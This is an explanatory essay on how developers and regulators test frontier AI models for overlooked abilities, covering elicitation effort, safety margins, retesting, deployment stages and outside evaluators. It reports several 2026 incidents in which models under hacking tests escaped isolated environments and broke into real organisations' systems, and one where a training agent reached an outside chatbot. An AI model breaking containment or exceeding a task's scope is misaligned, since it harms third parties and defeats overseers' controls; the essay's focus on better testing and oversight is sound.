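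The position in Europe is less certain. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and exempts only those built solely for scientific research and development. One of the Act's explanatory recitals adds that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. On that reading, a developer would have to give regulators a detailed report on many of its internal models. Yet Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly general descriptions of safety procedures for models used only internally, and nobody has tested the question yet.

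A regulator with strong powers may still not know when to use them. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy request a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up the model). Officials would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have few clues if the model had no customers.

These laws are better at revealing what a company knows than what it has missed. A quarterly summary can cover only the risks the developer has assessed, and an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong. A company that had never tested its model on ciphers could have complied fully without mentioning that the model could break one.

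Stix and colleagues propose that developers write a report on each advanced model's abilities and safeguards before they begin using it internally, and share it with selected government agencies. The examination would then happen earlier, but it would still depend on what the developer had tested. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also collect confidential figures on how developers divide their computing power and how often AI systems try to subvert the developers' work. A regulator who saw a large share of a company's computing power going to a model with no customers would know which model to ask about, though the figures would not describe any hidden skill.

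## How should testing change if developers may not know what their models can do?

Because disclosure laws cover only what a company already knows, finding overlooked abilities depends mainly on testing. Testers could commit a stated minimum of effort to eliciting a model's abilities, report an upper bound beside each score, and leave a safety margin below each danger threshold. They could also retest old models when methods improve, test new ones before staff use them, and bring in outside experts in fields the developer doesn't know. Companies and governments already do parts of all six of these things, but a series of break-ins in 2026 showed how much their tests could miss.

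### How the break-ins came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they got out of their isolated environment. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report on the attack says an internal service the models were misusing became unstable and stopped on 4 July. Staff began treating the problem as a security incident the next day.

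OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. The three cases involved six of 141,006 test runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue*. Reading the records of 300 runs chosen at random would have given about a 1.3% chance of finding at least one of the six.

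Anthropic's search had also left out a set of records, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months even though Anthropic had the record of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan of 481 million records picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

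The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found another case in its own work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did at the time, but it no longer does so by default.

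These were all hacking tests, so the testers already expected the models to be able to hack. They had not expected the models to cross the boundaries of the test, and counting solved challenges would not have revealed that they did. Testers therefore need to check how a model reached its result as well as whether it succeeded. Anthropic's search suggests that they can do much of this with little extra work, by having a model read existing records.

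### How much effort is enough?

Seven of the twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said they would try to elicit their models' full capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The EU code of practice asks signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what a realistic criminal could get out of the model. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required tests on models without safety training and, at a minimum, some fine-tuning to make them follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

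None of these texts specifies a number of attempts or a computing budget. A minimum standard for testing could specify these, as well as the tools the model gets and the number of days a skilled person spends improving its results. Suppose a company tests a model on 50 tasks, each attempt costs $20, and the model succeeds in 1% of attempts at every task. Trying each task once costs $1,000 and has about a 40% chance of producing any success. Trying each task 100 times costs $100,000 and is almost certain to produce at least one.

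The attack on HAWK also cost roughly $100,000. A frontier developer can easily spend that once, but it adds up over dozens of fields, and a small company or a university may not be able to afford it even once. A sensible compromise is to spend a modest minimum on every field and much more on those where the model comes close to a threshold or its score is still rising.

Another weakness of a fixed minimum is that testers may stop as soon as they reach it. Anthropic would have missed the attack on AES if its researcher had stopped after the first runs. A company could therefore add a rule that testing continues as long as the latest round of work has raised the score.

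More thorough tests are also more dangerous, as the break-ins showed. Thieves would want a model whose refusals have been trained away, and giving it realistic tools increases the harm it could do by accident. Cutting off internet access reduces the risk but makes the test less like a real attack, so testers may underestimate what the model can do. They can recover some of the realism by building a convincing copy of a network, provided they check that it is isolated before each run.

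The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of making a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. The test avoids creating a pathogen, but the result depends on how closely the simulated steps resemble the real ones.

### An upper bound and a margin

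OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats the result of a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do. That is correct, but a decision-maker can't learn from a lower bound alone how much more the model might be capable of. Anthropic's 2025 policy went a little further and asked staff to forecast, informally, how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next round of tests. A company could publish such a forecast as a number beside the score.

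Suppose a company decides that a model would be dangerous if it could complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 20% in the test. The odds of success are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If better elicitation multiplies the odds by 5, they become 1.25, and the success rate is

1.25 / (1 + 1.25) ≈ 56%

The first result therefore did not show that the model was safe. The assumed improvement is not extreme, since worked examples alone multiplied the odds that PaLM would solve a word problem by about six.

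To find the margin, the company can run the same calculation backwards. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1, and dividing by 5 gives odds of 0.2, or a success rate of about 17%. The company should respond to any score above 17%, even though the danger threshold is 50%.

The test score also depends partly on luck. If the model solved 10 of 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 11% to 33%. A fivefold increase in the odds would raise the upper figure to 71%. The company could then report that the model completed 20% of the tasks and might complete as many as 71% with better methods. The 71% is a cautious bound, not a forecast, because it assumes both bad luck in the sample and a large gain from elicitation. It could still be too low if somebody invents a technique that improves the odds more than fivefold.

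The EU code already calls for a margin but leaves its size to the company. Under the code, companies should define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to be triggered before a model reaches a critical level of ability, and says the company may adjust them if progress speeds up.

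According to its framework, OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. By December of that year, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. This approach proved useful with Astra. OpenAI had tightened security more than three weeks before its *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's critical hacking ability on 1 September 2026.

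The main objection to a wide margin is that it produces false alarms. Suppose a false alarm costs $10 million in delays and extra safeguards, and missing a dangerous model costs $1 billion on average. Acting is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%. But if a company acts on many such small chances, nearly all of its alarms will be false. Staff may stop taking them seriously, and safeguards will get in the way of biologists and security researchers with legitimate questions.

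When an alarm goes off, the company should therefore first run a more thorough test, and in the meantime impose restrictions that it can lift quickly. *The Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), points out that better measurement reduces the need for large margins. In the example, if testers have already tried the best known methods and expect any later ones to at most double the odds, the alarm can go off at 33% instead of 17%. The company thus recovers some of the money it spends on elicitation by having fewer false alarms.

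### Testing old models again

A test result can go out of date even if the model hasn't changed, because somebody may find a better way to use the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new assessment after six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. The EU code asks companies to update their report on a model when new tools or more computation change what it can do, and at least every six months for their most capable models. OpenAI's framework requires staff to record the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. A much better scaffold would be one such condition.

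An old model can be worth retesting even when its successor is more capable. It may have weaker safeguards, because it passed its tests when testers could get less out of it. The models most worth retesting are those that scored just below a threshold and are still available. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can add safeguards after a bad result, but one that has published the weights can only warn people, since it cannot recall the copies.

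Retesting would also help the company set its margin. If this year's methods triple the odds of success for last year's models, a reasonable first guess is that next year's methods will do the same for the current ones. The company can check its upper bounds in the same way. Bounds meant to hold 95% of the time should turn out too low for about one old model in 20, and if they fail much more often, the company has been underestimating its models. Retesting takes less work than building a new test, because the tasks and the scoring already exist. Contamination is also less of a problem, since an old model without web access cannot have seen answers published after its training.

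### Before staff begin to use a model

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI set out three stages in the life of a new model, with a safety review before it moves from one to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different safeguards for each stage because what the model can access changes between stages.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet | Isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's strongest models try to break the isolation |
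| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | Training to behave as intended, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring | Whether the model evades restrictions, how it handles replays of past programming work, and how easy it is to monitor |
| External deployment | Customers' tasks and systems | The same training and filters, with investigations of misuse afterwards | More safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testers |

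OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence of safety falls short. It relies on isolation during research because it does not think training alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm at that stage. Isolation can also fail, as it did on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

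Some abilities appear during training, before any of these reviews. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The month before, the company had put its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Small runs use less compute and can reveal some abilities before a larger run begins, but they can miss an ability that appears only in a large one.

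Google DeepMind's framework also covers large internal deployments of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research. OpenAI's governance framework is narrower and covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

Tests before internal deployment will still miss things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by staff of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. This is a good reason to let a small group use a model under close monitoring before everyone else does. Doing so also shortens the delay to the company's own research.

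The checks that OpenAI lists before internal deployment mostly concern how a model behaves, so they are less likely to reveal an unexpected skill. For example, a well-behaved model that could break a widely used cipher might pass them all, because it would break the cipher only if somebody asked it to.

### Outside testers

In November 2026 OpenAI invited Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will independently evaluate its models' behaviour, its safeguards and its monitoring. The rules cover secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Two months earlier, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

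Giving outside evaluators access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had negotiated the right to say when evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Readers still have to trust METR, but this is better than relying on Anthropic's own account.

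Secrecy can be justified in such reports. Publishing a prompt or scaffold that brings out a dangerous skill would help criminals use that skill, so a company should usually give the full method only to government testers and other cleared experts. It can still publish the score, the upper bound and the effort spent on the test. Song and colleagues recommend research on secure systems that would let outsiders test a model thoroughly without being able to steal it.

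A shortage of specialists may be harder to overcome. OpenAI's four assessors are experts on AI. Outsiders like them are well placed to find out whether a model hides its reasoning or evades monitoring, but they are less likely to recognise a new attack on a cipher or a new way to make a toxin. The EU code calls for independent testers with suitable qualifications, but lets a company do without them if it has made a reasonable effort to find them and failed, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

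Developers could invite specialists from many fields for short periods. Two people from each of 30 fields, working for two weeks each, would take 120 weeks in total, or less than two and a half years of one person's time. Each pair would need help from someone who knows how to draw out a model's abilities, since academic experts often test outdated models with poor settings. Developers would learn most from fields that their standard tests leave out. The specialists could also identify which surprising results deserve a second test and help check them.

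### Would a limit on perplexity avoid the problem?

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. Companies would go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They suggested measuring this with a metric from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the company's figures for it eight days earlier.

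Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to do this, which is called pretraining, and later use reinforcement learning. After pretraining, they can give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. If that probability is always 1 in 8, the perplexity is 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss.

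Loss is a very attractive measure for a developer worried about hidden abilities because it needs no elicitation. A model cannot refuse the test or misunderstand the prompt, and no expert has to mark the answers. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

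Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's models differ even more:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
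| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan adds that a company can shift its loss by changing how it organises training or formats the test. Each company also measures loss with its own software, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. A limit on loss might also make AI more dangerous by pushing companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

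These examples are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but by Kaplan's own account, Pachocki suggested limits based on loss "and other measurements". GPT-4.5's low loss may also mean that it had more latent capability than o3, which further training could have brought out. If so, a limit on loss would have given a useful early warning, while the capability index measured only what the model could already show.

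Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first two depend on elicitation, so they would need the same upper bounds and margins as any other test. Companies could adopt both kinds of limit and stop at whichever they reached first. The loss limit would cause some false alarms, but it would also protect against abilities that tests had not elicited. Any such limit would have to apply before release. Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic has not released, and the latest, from November, scores well above Claude Fable 5.2.
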